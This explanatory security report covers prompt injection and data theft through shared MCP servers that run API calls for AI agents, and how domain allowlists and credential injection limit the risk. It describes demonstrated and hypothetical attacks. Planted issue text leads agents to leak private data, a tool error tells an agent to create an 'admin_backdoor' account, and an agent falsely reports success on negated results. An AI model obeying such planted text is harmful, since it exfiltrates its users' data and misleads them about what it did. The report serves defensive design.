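# Prompt injection and data theft through a shared server that makes API calls for AI agents

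## What is a shared execution server, and how could a planted instruction make it leak data?

A shared execution server is a program that makes requests to many online services on behalf of AI agents. An agent asks for an action, such as reading a document or posting a message, and the server sends the request to the right service and returns the reply. Developers build such servers because one connection is easier to maintain than fifty. But this gives a single program access to a team's documents, messages and code, and a language model decides what that program does. The model may follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in the text it reads, which security researchers call prompt injection. If the injection works, the stranger can make the server send private data to any destination they choose. The usual precaution is a list of the internet domains that the server may contact.

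### Agents, APIs and keys

Here, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. The model itself only produces text. Software around it provides descriptions of the available tools. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model then chooses its next step. This repeats until the model stops making tool calls.

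The text in front of the model is called the context window, and its size is limited and measured in tokens (fragments of words, a few characters each). The user's request, the tool descriptions and every tool result share this window, which is why prompt injection works. The servers described below exist because the window's size is limited.

Most useful tools reach an outside service through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests the service accepts from other programs. An API consists of operations, also called endpoints. On GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code, one operation creates an "issue" (a public bug report or request) and another lists existing issues. The calling program identifies itself with an API key or access token, a long secret string attached to each request. The service acts for whoever presents the key, within the key's permissions,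 and cannot check who or what prompted the request.

Many companies publish a machine-readable description of their API in a common format called an OpenAPI specification. It lists each operation, its inputs and the structure of the reply. A program can read this file and work out how to call a service that its developer never considered, which makes a general-purpose server feasible.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. In the example that the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) published with their July 2026 version, a call is a web request of a few lines that names a tool, "search", and passes it one argument, "otters". The maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software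 kits. Anthropic, in *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), called MCP the industry standard for connecting agents to applications. Anthropic created MCP, so this is not an independent judgment, but the download figures make it plausible.

Some agents also write code and have a server run it. Because nobody has reviewed that code, developers run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files, secrets and the network. In network security, egress is traffic that leaves a system, and exfiltration is moving private data to where an outsider can read it.

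### Two tools for a whole API

An MCP server usually gives the agent one tool per API operation. Every tool's description is loaded into the context window at the start, even if the agent never uses the tool. mcp.directory's *MCP context bloat* cites one user's measurement from November 2025, in which seven ordinary servers took up 67,300 tokens, a third of a 200,000-token window, before the user had typed anything.

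This approach doesn't work for a large API. Cloudflare, which sells network, security and hosting services, has an API with over 2,500 endpoints. According to Cloudflare's documentation, a conventional server for the whole API would need 2,594 tools, with descriptions totaling about 1.17 million tokens. Removing every optional parameter would cut that to around 244,000 tokens, still more than many models can fit in their context.

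Cloudflare's answer was to offer two tools in place of the 2,594. Matt Carey, in *Code Mode*, announced the server in February 2026. One tool, `search`, looks up API operations, and the other, `execute`, runs them. Their two descriptions together take about 1,000 tokens, and that number stays the same however many operations the API has. Code Mode is Cloudflare's name for its version; the general design is the search-and-execute pattern. (Cloudflare has since added a third tool, for searching its documentation.)

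Carey's worked example starts with a user who asks an agent to protect a website against a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a site with traffic until it fails. The agent reads some documentation and learns which kind of security rule it needs. Then it goes to the server:

1. It calls `search`. The input is a few lines of JavaScript that the model has just written, which filter the OpenAPI specification for paths that mention firewalls or rulesets. The server runs the code in a sandbox and returns ten matching operations.
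2. It calls `search` again, this time to look inside one of the ten and find the exact label that Cloudflare uses for the protection in question.
3. It calls `execute`, with code that asks the API which rulesets the website already has. There are three, and the relevant one is among them.
4. It calls `execute` again, with code that fetches the current settings of two of those rulesets in one go.

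The agent takes four tool calls to get from a vague request to the settings it would have to change. Only the fragments of the specification that the model's code picks out enter the context window.

The actual token saving is probably a little smaller than the 99.9% that Cloudflare advertises. Cloudflare did the count itself and compared its design with a hypothetical server. Its figure of 1,000 tokens covers only the fixed overhead, not the code that the model writes or the results that come back. Even if these add several thousand tokens per task, the saving is still very large, and the pattern will very likely spread.

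The `execute` tool matters most for security. It runs code in a sandbox that has no file system and cannot contact the outside world directly unless the developer allows it. Cloudflare's *Build a search and execute MCP server*, a guide for developers who want to copy the design, describes how the code reaches an API. The code calls a function named `codemode.request()` with a method (read, create, change or delete), a path and sometimes data. Software outside the sandbox joins the path to the fixed address of the one API that the server covers and attaches the user's access token, which never enters the sandbox. It then sends the request and passes the reply back to the code.

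Engineers call this credential injection. A hijacked model cannot print or post a key that it has never seen. But it can still use the key's permissions, because the request function attaches the key to any valid request the code makes. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* states that code execution does not replace authorization, and that developers must enforce permissions themselves in the software that handles the request. When a user first connects to Cloudflare's own server, they choose which permissions to grant, and the agent gets no others.

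A single `execute` call can also contain many API requests, with the output of one feeding the next, and the intermediate data need not appear in the context window. This helps when an agent has to go through forty pages of results, but it also means that someone who approves the agent's tool calls one by one may be approving a small program. The guide notes that the software kit has no lasting approval step for each request within a call, and leaves it to the developer to add one. It also labels Code Mode experimental and advises caution in production.

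### Fifty-six services behind one server

Cloudflare's server covers only Cloudflare's own API, so every request through it goes to Cloudflare. Carey says that agents rarely talk to only one service and that Cloudflare plans to put many MCP servers behind a single gateway with the same two-tool interface, but an independent developer did this first.

deeflect's *Universal MCP Server* describes a project called Universal CodeMode, which puts 56 APIs behind one pair of `search` and `execute` tools. The developer, who publishes under the name deeflect, had an agent that needed all of them and did not want to run 56 servers. To add another service, an administrator gives the server that service's OpenAPI specification. The two tools stay as they are, and every agent that connects can use the new service at once. In the developer's own setup several agents, running on models from different companies,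 share the server.

The project is small. According to *codemode* (2026), its entry in the open-source software index ecosyste.ms, the repository was created on 20 February 2026, the same day mcp.directory gives for Cloudflare's announcement. In those records, the last change dates from mid-March, and the project had four stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) and no copies by other developers. Its author calls it a working first version that nobody has yet tried in production with real agents at scale.

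The project is still worth examining because its developer, deeflect, directly addresses security, which is often missing from announcements of this kind. The developer admits that running arbitrary API calls through one server "sounds like a security nightmare". To reduce the risk, the project lets only an administrator add or remove services, times out slow requests, and discards each API key after one use. The server can also contact only the domains on a fixed list, a domain allowlist, which deeflect calls "probably the most important piece". According to deeflect, if a prompt injection makes the agent try to send data to an outsider's server, the attempt fails at the network level, beneath the application's own code.

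That claim is plausible, but the post doesn't show that it was tested. The developer ran thirteen tests against real services, and all passed, but none of the eight named in the post tries to reach a domain that isn't on the allowed list. Whether the network itself refuses such requests depends on how Cloudflare's platform handles outgoing requests, which needs to be examined separately.

The project's documents also differ on who handles the keys. In the blog post, the agent passes a key to `execute` as one of the inputs. In the instructions that accompany the code, the user puts the key into a connection setting, and the server adds it to the outgoing request, much as Cloudflare's does. A key passed as a tool input enters the context window, where the model could follow a planted instruction to repeat it, but a key in the connection settings never enters the context window. The code's instructions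 also have the user open a separate connection for each API, so an agent working with GitHub and Notion would hold two connections to one server, while the blog post describes a single entry covering the entire catalogue.

### Instructions in the wrong place

Software developer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them because the program has mixed the visitor's text with its own commands. Language models have a worse form of this weakness. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that everything a model receives is joined into one sequence of tokens, including the user's request and any web page the user wants summarized. The model has no reliable way to tell which text it should take instructions from, so if the page contains a sentence that looks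 like an instruction, the model may carry it out.

A planted instruction does not always work. Models are not deterministic, so the same text can fail on one run and succeed on the next. Developers can tell the model to ignore instructions in documents, which helps some of the time, but an attacker can try any number of phrasings at almost no cost per attempt.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce something its maker has forbidden, such as a recipe for napalm. In a prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong and is usually the victim. Willison thinks this confusion is harmful because it leads developers to conclude that prompt injection only embarrasses the model maker and doesn't concern them.

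A successful injection does not by itself cost anybody any data. Willison named three conditions that turn it into theft, and called the combination the lethal trifecta:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written.
- It has some way of communicating with the outside that could carry the data off.

The attack works only if the same agent can read an attacker's text, access private data, and send data out, all at the same time. If the agent can't access private data, there is nothing to steal, and if it never reads text from outsiders, the attacker has no way to give it instructions.

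Ordinary tools easily meet the conditions. People often connect a tool to give the assistant access to private data. Every email brings in untrusted content, since anybody can write to an inbox. Willison's example is an email that asks the assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages. He considers the ways to send data out almost limitless. Any tool can do it if it can make a web request, load an image (the request can carry data in the image's address), or show the user a link to click.

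Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in which products had this flaw, among them ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Anthropic's Claude app. Vendors fixed nearly all of them quickly, usually by closing the route by which data could leave, but these fixes did not stop the models from following planted text. A domain allowlist also restricts where data can go, which counts in its favour because vendors have most often taken this approach. But each of those vendors controlled the whole product and knew which routes it had. When users combine tools from several sources, nobody has that control and knowledge, and Willison criticises MCP for encouraging people to do this. He advises such users to avoid the combination entirely. For anyone whose agent needs to read strangers' messages, consult internal notes and send replies, that means giving up the agent.

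### It has worked on GitHub twice

Public issues on GitHub are a convenient place to plant text because strangers are supposed to write there. In May 2025 the Zurich security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on GitHub's official MCP server in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. The attacker posts a malicious issue in a public repository. When the owner's agent reads the issue, it fetches data from the owner's private repositories and leaks it. Willison observed that this one server met all three conditions: it reads public issues, it can read private code, and it can leak that code by creating a pull request (a proposed change to a repository).

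heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the demonstration exploited no bug in the server, and that the agent could read the private repositories because it worked with the user's own account. The trade publication DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that the researchers said the same and described the weakness as architectural. A user who checked each action before approving it could stop the attack, but the researchers suspected that many users choose "always allow".

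A year later, the security company Noma Security found much the same problem in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer feature in which agents respond to events in a repository. Sasi Levi reports in *GitLost* that an attacker without any credentials could post a crafted issue in an organization's public repository and extract data from its private ones. In this case the agent itself posted the data as a public comment, according to Cross (2026) in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues*. Cross adds that there have been no confirmed cases of real-world exploitation. Both cases are demonstrations by researchers, which show that the attack works on real products but provide little evidence of how often criminals use it.

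### An agent that sorts issues

A shared execution server can give an agent access to more services. Suppose a small software company has a public GitHub repository, where anyone with a free account can report a problem. The company has connected one agent to GitHub and three other services through a single connection to a shared execution server. The company's workspace in Notion, an online document service, holds the team's notes on known bugs and a private page with the terms of every customer's contract. The agent posts a daily summary to Slack, the team's chat service, and uses SendGrid, an email API, to reply to people who have reported bugs. Universal CodeMode's catalogue includes all four services, so this combination is plausible.

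In this example, the company has been fairly careful. The server holds a key for each service and attaches it only after a request has left the sandbox, so neither the model nor its code ever has access to a key. For now, though, the server will send requests to any address on the internet.

An employee asks the agent to sort the past week's new issues into bugs, feature requests and duplicates. The agent calls `search` to find the GitHub operation that lists issues, and then `execute` to fetch them. Thirty of the thirty-one issues are genuine. The other begins as a report about a crash on startup, with a version number and a plausible error message. Further down, the attacker asks whatever AI system is processing the issue to find the page about customer contracts in the team's Notion workspace and send the text to a web address the attacker controls, supposedly for "diagnostics". The request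 is worded as part of the sorting procedure. The attacker has never seen the workspace and does not need to know the page's title, because the agent can search for it.

Perhaps the model ignores the paragraph. Then the attacker has lost a few minutes, and can file another issue tomorrow with different wording.

If the model follows the planted instruction, the agent already has the tools to carry it out. It calls `search` to look up the Notion operations that find and read a page. Then it calls `execute` with perhaps ten lines of code that find the page, read its text, and send the text to the address in the issue. The server attaches the company's Notion key to the Notion requests as usual, because the key is meant to let this agent read Notion pages. The last request, which sends the text to the address in the issue, needs no key.

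The contract terms are now in a log file on the attacker's machine, though nobody has stolen a credential or escaped from the sandbox. Security engineers call a server in this position a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate authority that somebody without that authority has tricked into acting for them. The agent goes back to labeling issues and posts the day's summary to Slack, and the employee finds thirty-one sorted issues.

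## What changes when every API sits behind one server?

Four separate servers, one for each service, would probably not have protected the company's contract terms. An agent connected to all four could have read the planted issue through the GitHub server and the contract page through the Notion server, putting both texts in the same context window. It could then have emailed the terms to the attacker through the SendGrid server. Willison's three conditions apply to the agent, so splitting up the servers doesn't help while one agent still uses all of them. Separate servers also add a risk. According to Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a post on a security research blog, the names and descriptions of a server's tools go straight into the model's prompt, so a malicious server can hijack a conversation even if the agent never calls one of its tools.

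But separate servers did limit agents by accident, because each one took up space in the context window. At the average size of the seven servers mentioned earlier, 56 servers would need about 540,000 tokens, nearly three times a 200,000-token window, so nobody would connect an agent to 56 services that way. A shared server with two tools removes this limit, and with it a good reason to leave a service out. An agent with 56 services can read from one and write to another in 3,080 combinations, far more than any administrator can think through.

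Sharing matters even more when somebody breaks into the server itself, for instance through a software bug. The intruder can then get the keys for every service behind the server, instead of only the GitHub keys that a GitHub-only server would hold.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

The confused deputy problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) named it, based on an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into executable code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded each customer's usage in a billing file, which customers had no permission to change. In the attack described in UT Austin's lecture slides, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, a customer names the billing file as the destination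 for the debugging output. The operating system checks whether the compiler may write to that file, and because it may, the compiler overwrites the billing records.

Every check worked as its designers intended. The compiler had permissions from both the customer and the system, and nothing in the request showed which it was using. Hardy gave his remedy in the subtitle, "or why capabilities might have been invented". A capability is a token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. If customers had needed to give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, they couldn't have given it one for the billing file instead, because they didn't have one.

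In the issue-sorting example, Notion likewise checks only whether the company's key may read the contract page. The shared server is more vulnerable than the Tymshare compiler, which always ran the same code, because a language model writes new code for the server to run for each task, possibly after reading the attacker's text. The server may also hold permissions for dozens of services.

### Reading and writing in one run

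Connecting two services takes very little code. In an example from Cloudflare, a program fetches the weather in London and, if it is sunny, emails the team. A program just as short could steal data by fetching a contract page and emailing it to a stranger.

With one tool per operation, the agent would fetch the page in one call and send the email in another. Someone who approves each call would at least see that an email containing contract terms was going to an unfamiliar address. When a single program does both, that person approves it before it has fetched the page, and monitoring software that watches the context window may never see the text. *V8 Sandbox*, from MetaMCP, a small project that connects several servers, describes combining calls as an advantage because one call does the work of four round trips to the model.

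At least one shared server, Universal CodeMode, doesn't seem to allow this in either of the versions that deeflect describes. In the blog post, `execute` sends a single request. In the README (the instructions that accompany the code), it runs a program, but each connection covers only one API. An agent moving data from Notion to GitHub would therefore need two calls, and the data would pass through the context window between them.

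### A test of code execution

*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs for agents that call tools. In the ordinary design, which the researchers call "context-coupled", every tool description and every result goes through the model's context. In the "context-decoupled" design, the agent writes one program that makes all the calls, and only the final result comes back. They built their version on Anthropic's code-execution design, in which the agent finds its tools by looking through files and folders. An agent using a search-and-execute server finds operations differently, but the later steps are much the same. The model writes a program, the server runs it, and if it fails, the model reads the error and writes another.

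The performance comparison used 34 tasks from MCP-Bench, a collection of tasks for agents that use real MCP servers. The tasks covered ten servers with 94 tools in total. Twenty tasks needed one server, ten needed two, and four needed three. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini) attempted the tasks under both designs, and three judges based on GPT-4o scored the results.

Code execution used fewer tokens and less time. Ordinary agents often needed dozens of turns where the code-writing agents mostly needed one. The paper describes the token savings as substantial and growing with task complexity, but gives no percentage. Quality was about the same for tasks on one or two servers. On some three-server tasks the code-writing agents did worse, typically because the program left out a condition that a step-by-step agent could have found along the way. Four tasks are too few to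 show how often this happens, and these are the tasks that most resemble work on a shared server.

For the security analysis, they used MAESTRO, a framework for listing the threats to AI agents layer by layer, and arrived at sixteen classes of attack:

| Stage | Classes of attack |
|---|---|
| Finding tools | Instructions hidden in file or folder names; misleading tool names |
| Writing the program | Hostile text in the user's input, earlier context or retrieved data; misleading error messages |
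| Running the program | Tool output that becomes part of the code; tool output that alters a database query or system command; disguised code that gets past checks and activates later |
| Reading the result | False values that distort later decisions; malformed replies that confuse the software; false claims about permissions |
| Damage once hostile code runs | Executing an attacker's text as code; calling the operating system; sending data out; opening files outside the permitted folder; using up computing resources; trying to escape the sandbox |

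They tried four of the sixteen attacks, one from each of the first four stages, on a made-up database of people and the doors they may open. In one, a file description told the agent to negate the user's condition. When asked who had access to door C, the agent returned the people who didn't and reported success. In another, the description of a connection tool told the agent to always refresh the session after connecting. Refreshing invalidated the connection, so the agent's program failed, and the agent kept writing new programs that failed the same way.

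A third attack used a tool that returned John's passkey when the agent asked for Emma's. The agent then listed John's doors as Emma's, with code that looked correct to anyone who inspected it. In the last and most worrying attack, a tool raised an error whose text told the agent to create an administrator account named `admin_backdoor` with full access. The agent read the error as it would any other, and its next program created the account before addressing the user's question. In all of these attacks, the programs stayed inside the sandbox and made only calls that it allowed.

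Felendler and colleagues report that the first two attacks worked on both designs and the others only on code execution. It's hard to see why the others would be limited to code execution, since an ordinary agent also reads error messages, can also call a tool that adds a user, and would pass on a false passkey just as readily. The single program does remove a chance for someone to intervene between steps, as Felendler and colleagues point out for the endless-loop attack.

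The security tests are thin in other respects. The researchers ran them on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and write that success rates were consistent across the models, but they don't give the rates or the number of trials. Both models are well behind current ones, which may resist some of these instructions. In every attack the adversary also controlled part of the tool server, which is far more than a stranger with a GitHub account has. (Services often repeat rejected input in their error messages, though, so a stranger might get text into one without controlling the service.)

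None of the four attacks stole data. Sending data out is on the list of sixteen, and a summary table marks its layer as tested, but the only experiment in that layer was the false passkey.

The paper also presents three defences: a check of the generated code before it runs, a sandbox with limits on time and resources, and a separate language model that looks for planted instructions in tool descriptions, results and error messages. Together they blocked all four attacks in every trial, but the paper acknowledges that the trials did not include attackers who knew about the defences and could adapt to them. The results therefore support a fairly narrow conclusion, that a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing the calls it is allowed to make. They don't measure how likely data theft through a shared server is.

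### Where the keys are

How much a hijacked agent can steal depends on whether the model ever sees the keys, and deeflect's README and blog post differ on this. The README's connection setting uses a header, a labelled line that the user's own software sends with each request. The README probably describes the newer version, because its instructions already use the custom web address that the blog post lists as planned.

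If the agent passes the key itself, as in the blog post, a hijacked model could put it into a public GitHub comment. The attacker could then use the key from another computer until somebody revokes it, bypassing the server's domain list and logs. With four services, one successful injection could expose four keys. The server discards each key after one use, as deeflect promises, but the agent still has its own copy. According to MCP.Directory's *MCP Security 2026*, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security flaws, puts this kind of exposure, including secrets stored in the model's memory, first in its list for MCP.

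With the key in a header, the attacker in the example would still get the company's contract terms, because the hijacked agent can use the key without reading it. But the theft has to go through the server, within whatever limits the server sets, and it ends when the agent stops following the attacker's instructions.

The header arrangement has two weak points. The README tells users to put the key in a plain-text settings file on their own computer, where an agent that can open local files might be able to read it. The README also says that keys "never touch our servers", which can't be right for the hosted version, because the same paragraph says the server receives the key with each request and adds it to the outgoing call. The server may store nothing, but whoever runs it or breaks into it could copy the keys for all 56 services as they pass through.

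Hiding a key from the model also fails to protect it if the model can choose where the server sends the key. Contentful, a service that stores text and images for websites, has an MCP server with tools for exporting and importing content. *CVE-2026-53957* (Hatagale, 2026), a report from the security company SecureLayer7, describes a flaw in which these tools accepted a host or proxy address from the model. An attacker who could influence the model could make the server send its own management token to an address the attacker chose. Contentful fixed the flaw in version 1.7.19. In a draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Mohiuddin proposes a general rule that servers must treat every input to a tool call as untrusted.

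### Tampering with the catalogue

A shared server also depends on its catalogue, the stored OpenAPI specifications that tell agents what each service can do. In *universal-codemode* (deeflect, 2026), an administrator adds an API by sending the server the API's name, the address of its specification, the base address for requests, a list of permitted hosts, and the header that should carry the key. The server then downloads the specifications again every week.

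Whoever controls the address of a specification can change it after the administrator has looked at it, and the new version can reach every agent that uses the API within a week. This is a risk because models read the descriptions in a specification, which are written in ordinary English. Embrace The Red put an instruction into the description of an API connected to ChatGPT, and the instruction controlled ChatGPT's reply. In a test with Claude, the instructions were in invisible characters, so even a careful reviewer would have seen nothing wrong. A search-and-execute server is a little harder to attack this way because only the parts of the specification that match a search enter the model's context. The attacker would have to put the instructions in an operation that agents often look up.

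The risk of a tampered specification is small for GitHub or Stripe, since an attacker would first have to compromise the company that publishes it. The risk is larger for obscure APIs, and deeflect plans to import specifications in bulk from a directory of more than 2,000. Nobody is likely to read them all, let alone every week. The administrator sets the base address and the permitted hosts separately, which limits the damage because a tampered specification shouldn't be able to add a destination by itself.

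The server also makes the weekly download itself, from outside the sandbox where agents' code runs. ToolHive, a tool for running MCP servers in isolation, had a flaw in a similar request. According to OffSeq's *GHSA-pr64-jmmf-jp54*, when ToolHive looked up how to log in to a remote server, it made the request from outside its sandbox and without its usual address checks. A malicious server could use this to make ToolHive contact machines on the private network. Universal CodeMode's README doesn't mention any checks on the addresses from which the server downloads specifications.

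The admin token is more dangerous than any specification, since its holder can register an API with any hosts they like, including their own server, which the host list is supposed to keep data away from. According to the blog post, the token also lets its holder delete entries, so an attacker who had it could probably delete the entry for GitHub and register another under the same name with their own base address. The next agent to use "GitHub" would then send its GitHub key to the attacker.

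This makes it important that no agent can get the admin token. But the blog post's instructions for running the server on one's own computer put the token in the same settings file that connects the agent to the server. A hijacked agent that can read this file could pass the token on or use it to register a new destination.

Checks at registration would help if the server repeated them when it used an entry. PolicyLayer's *FastGPT Stored MCP Tool URL SSRF* describes a failure to do this in FastGPT, a platform for building agents. FastGPT refused private network addresses when a user tried out a tool server directly, but it let users save the same addresses in a configuration and later connected to them without checking them.

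The two descriptions of Universal CodeMode also imply different domain lists. The blog post describes one list for the whole server, so with all 56 APIs loaded, code that needs only Notion could also contact Telegram, Reddit and Discord, where an attacker can easily have an account. In the README, each API has its own hosts, so code running on the Notion connection should be able to reach only Notion. This is much better, but it restricts only the code, so an agent connected to both Notion and Telegram can still read data from Notion and post it to Telegram.

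The deeflect entry in the ecosyste.ms index lists a security document in the project's repository, but shows no file for a threat model (an account of who might attack and how) or an outside audit. Glama's *Security Model & Threat Analysis*, which covers a comparable server, is more open about weak points. It warns that attackers can easily get around the server's filter for suspicious patterns, and tells users not to rely on the filter for security.

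### Other people's agents

Several agents share the server in deeflect's own setup, and the blog post describes a login for administrators but no way to tell one agent from another. If such a server also held the keys, an agent that sorts public bug reports would have the same access as one that handles payments, and an attacker would target the bug-report agent because it reads text from strangers. The design with keys in headers avoids this because each agent sends its own key and can do only what that key allows.

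The same is true of customers who share a hosted server. Their requests carry different keys, so GitHub or Notion will keep their data apart. The operator's software has to separate anything the server itself holds, such as stored results or logs, and one mistake there can expose many customers. Glama's *Index of Reported MCP-Based Security Vulnerabilities* lists a logic flaw in an MCP service that leaked data between customers. The recommended response was to shut the service down immediately and pause automatic reconnections until the operator had checked that it was safe. The customers also share the catalogue, so a poisoned specification or a replaced entry would affect all of them.

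### One place to set the rules

Despite these risks, a shared server gives a company one place to control what its agents do. Fifty-six separate servers may come from dozens of developers of varying competence. Felendler and colleagues cite a survey of 1,899 open-source MCP servers that found eight classes of vulnerability, five of which are not among the usual kinds of software bug. With one server, the company has one program to patch and one place to replace a leaked key.

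The server can also put rules between the agent's code and the services. In a version of Code Mode that Cloudflare documents, the code reaches each service through a "connector", and the software intercepts every call before the connector carries it out. The developer can require approval for the call or log it. A person could then approve the weather request and refuse the email, which would restore some of the control lost when the code makes several calls in a single run.

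*The Search/Execute MCP Design Pattern* (Totten, 2026) recommends giving each agent its own key with only the permissions it needs, and setting separate rules for each operation. An agent whose key only allows it to read website address records can't delete a server, even if it writes code that tries. Totten writes for Zuplo, which sells software for managing API traffic and so has an interest in central control, but the advice is sound. It would have helped in the example, where the agent that sorted issues needed the notes on known bugs but not the contract page.

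Logging takes more care than it does with separate tools. If one program makes five API calls, an ordinary request log shows five unrelated entries. Totten suggests recording what the agent searched for, the code it submitted and the result of each call under one session number, so an investigator can see that the same program read a contract page and sent a message. A company with separate servers would have to piece this together from several logs.

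These controls depend on the agent's code having no other way to reach the network. Cloudflare's *Egress control* describes a setting named `globalOutbound`, which intercepts every network request the sandboxed code makes. A developer can use it to block all traffic, add keys, log requests, or allow only certain destinations.

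## How does a domain allowlist work, and is it really enforced at the network level?

Suppose the company in the example gives its shared server a domain allowlist with one entry per service: `api.github.com`, `api.notion.com`, `slack.com` and `api.sendgrid.com`. The planted text still gets the model to write code that reads the contract page and sends it to the address in the issue, which is on a domain the attacker owns, say `crash-diagnostics.example`. Whether the contract terms leak now depends on which software checks that domain against the list, and whether the hijacked agent can change or bypass that software.

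deeflect claims that such a theft "fails at the network level, not just the application level". Checking this requires a look at what a web request contains and which software can read each part.

### One request, several chances to refuse it

The theft takes one `fetch()` call in the model's code, with a full web address, a method (POST, for sending data) and the contract text as the body. Normally the computer looks up the domain in DNS, the internet's address book, to get a numerical IP address. It connects to that address and begins a TLS handshake, which sets up the encryption for `https`. The first message of the handshake usually contains the domain name, unencrypted, in a field called SNI (server name indication), because one machine may host many websites. After the handshake, encryption hides the rest of the request, including the path, method and body.

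Software along the route can therefore read where the request is going, but not the contract terms. Network engineers divide network communication into numbered layers. Layers 3 and 4, which people usually mean by "the network level", handle addresses and connections. Layer 7, the application level, handles the request itself.

The table follows the request outward from the model. A proxy is a program that forwards other programs' traffic. A firewall is a set of rules, usually in the operating system, that accepts or drops traffic.

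| Where a refusal can happen | What it can read | Can a hijacked agent change or avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | Everything in the context window | Yes, the attacker has already taken it over |
| Rules in the agent's or the tool's code | The text of a command, or the inputs to a tool call | Often, by writing the command differently |
| The sandbox, which passes requests to a gateway program | Full address, method, headers and body | Only by escaping the sandbox or exploiting a mistake in the gateway |
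| A proxy that doesn't decrypt | Domain name and port | Only if traffic can go around the proxy, or if the name is false |
| A proxy that decrypts | Full address, method, headers and body | Only if traffic can go around the proxy, or if its rules have a gap |
| A firewall | IP address, port and type of traffic | Only with administrator rights on the machine |

The model's judgement doesn't help in this example because the model has already accepted the planted text. Rules that forbid certain commands are weak too. Coding agents often let users block any command that begins with `curl`, a common program for making web requests, but that won't catch a script that makes the same request in another way, and these agents write scripts routinely. *Secure agent setup*, from the documentation of the open-source project Apache Magpie, calls command rules "advisory" and the network allowlist the real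 control.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter setup for the coding agent Codex, which has no network access by default. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, so the model can't lift the restriction by writing a different command.

### What `globalOutbound` does

Cloudflare's sandbox for model-written code is a small isolated program called a dynamic Worker. Another program, the parent, creates it while running and passes it a set of options, one of which is `globalOutbound`. According to Cloudflare's *API reference*, the option controls two functions that code can use to reach the network: `fetch()`, which makes web requests, and `connect()`, which opens a raw connection. It has three possible states:

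- If the developer leaves it out, the sandbox inherits the parent's network access, which usually means the whole public internet.
- If the developer sets it to `null`, the sandbox has no network access, and every call to `fetch()` or `connect()` fails with an error.
- If the developer sets it to another program, a gateway, every such call goes to the gateway.

None of these states takes a list of domains. A "GlobalOutbound allowlist" is therefore a gateway program that contains a list, and somebody has to write it. The basic gateway in Cloudflare's guide forwards every request unchanged, with a comment to show where the developer can inspect or block it. For the company in the example, a gateway with a list could look like this:

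```
allowed = ["api.github.com", "api.notion.com",
           "slack.com", "api.sendgrid.com"]

when the sandboxed code makes a web request:
    host = the domain in the request's address
    if host does not exactly equal an entry in allowed:
        write host to the log
        return error 403, "destination not allowed"
    add the API key that belongs to host
    forward the request and return the reply
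```

The gateway receives the request before encryption, so it can read all of it without breaking TLS. This version checks only the domain, but a developer could add rules about the method, path or body.

It also chooses the key by destination, so the Notion key goes only to Notion. A Cloudflare sample does this too but has no allowlist. It adds a key to requests for one domain and forwards all other requests without one. A developer who copied it would keep the key out of the sandbox, but the contract page would still go to `crash-diagnostics.example`.

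Code can also open a raw connection with `connect()` and encrypt the traffic itself, which would hide the request from the gateway. The sample gateways define a handler only for `fetch()`. For a server that only makes API calls, the safest choice is to block `connect()` and test that the block works.

Cloudflare has another sandbox product, based on containers (isolated packages that each hold a program and the files it needs), which does have a built-in allowlist setting. Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* describes this setting, called `allowedHosts`. Once a developer fills it in, the sandbox blocks requests to any destination that isn't listed, before any of the developer's own code handles them. Without it, these containers, too, can reach the internet by default.

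### Leaving the code no address to fill in

Cloudflare recommends setting `globalOutbound` to `null` and giving the sandbox only specific functions, which it calls the most secure sandbox design. The Code Mode software kit does this by default. Code in the sandbox then has to use `codemode.request()`, which accepts a path rather than a full address.

The parent program supplies the domain, so model-written code has no place to enter the attacker's domain. If the code instead calls `fetch()` with the attacker's full address, the call fails.

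The parent still has to check the path. The sample code in Cloudflare's guide to building a search-and-execute server rejects any path that doesn't start with a slash. Without that check, if the fixed address is `https://api.example.com` and the code supplies `.crash-diagnostics.example/log` as the path, the two would join into `https://api.example.com.crash-diagnostics.example/log`, and the request would send the user's access token to the attacker's domain.

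This is a better design than a gateway with a list, at least for a server that covers one API, because there is no list for an administrator to get wrong or lengthen in a hurry. However, it would break existing libraries for most services, because they call `fetch()` themselves. Cloudflare suggests intercepting requests with a gateway when a developer needs those libraries.

### Is that the network level?

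The allowlist is enforced at the application level, not at the network level in the usual sense of the term. The gateway is an ordinary program that reads a web address and compares part of it with a list. No router or firewall is involved.

But this matters less than it seems, because the sandboxed code can't reach the gateway to change it. Cloudflare's runtime, the software that runs both programs, intercepts the calls and passes them on. Whatever code the model writes has no other way to reach the network unless the runtime has a flaw. So deeflect describes the mechanism wrongly but is probably right about the outcome, if the server really works this way.

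The two descriptions of Universal CodeMode also differ on that point. The README, which ecosyste.ms reproduces, labels the sandbox's restricted network "GlobalOutbound: host allowlist + auth", which matches Cloudflare's documentation. The code sketch in deeflect's blog post has no sandbox, and the server itself builds and sends the request.

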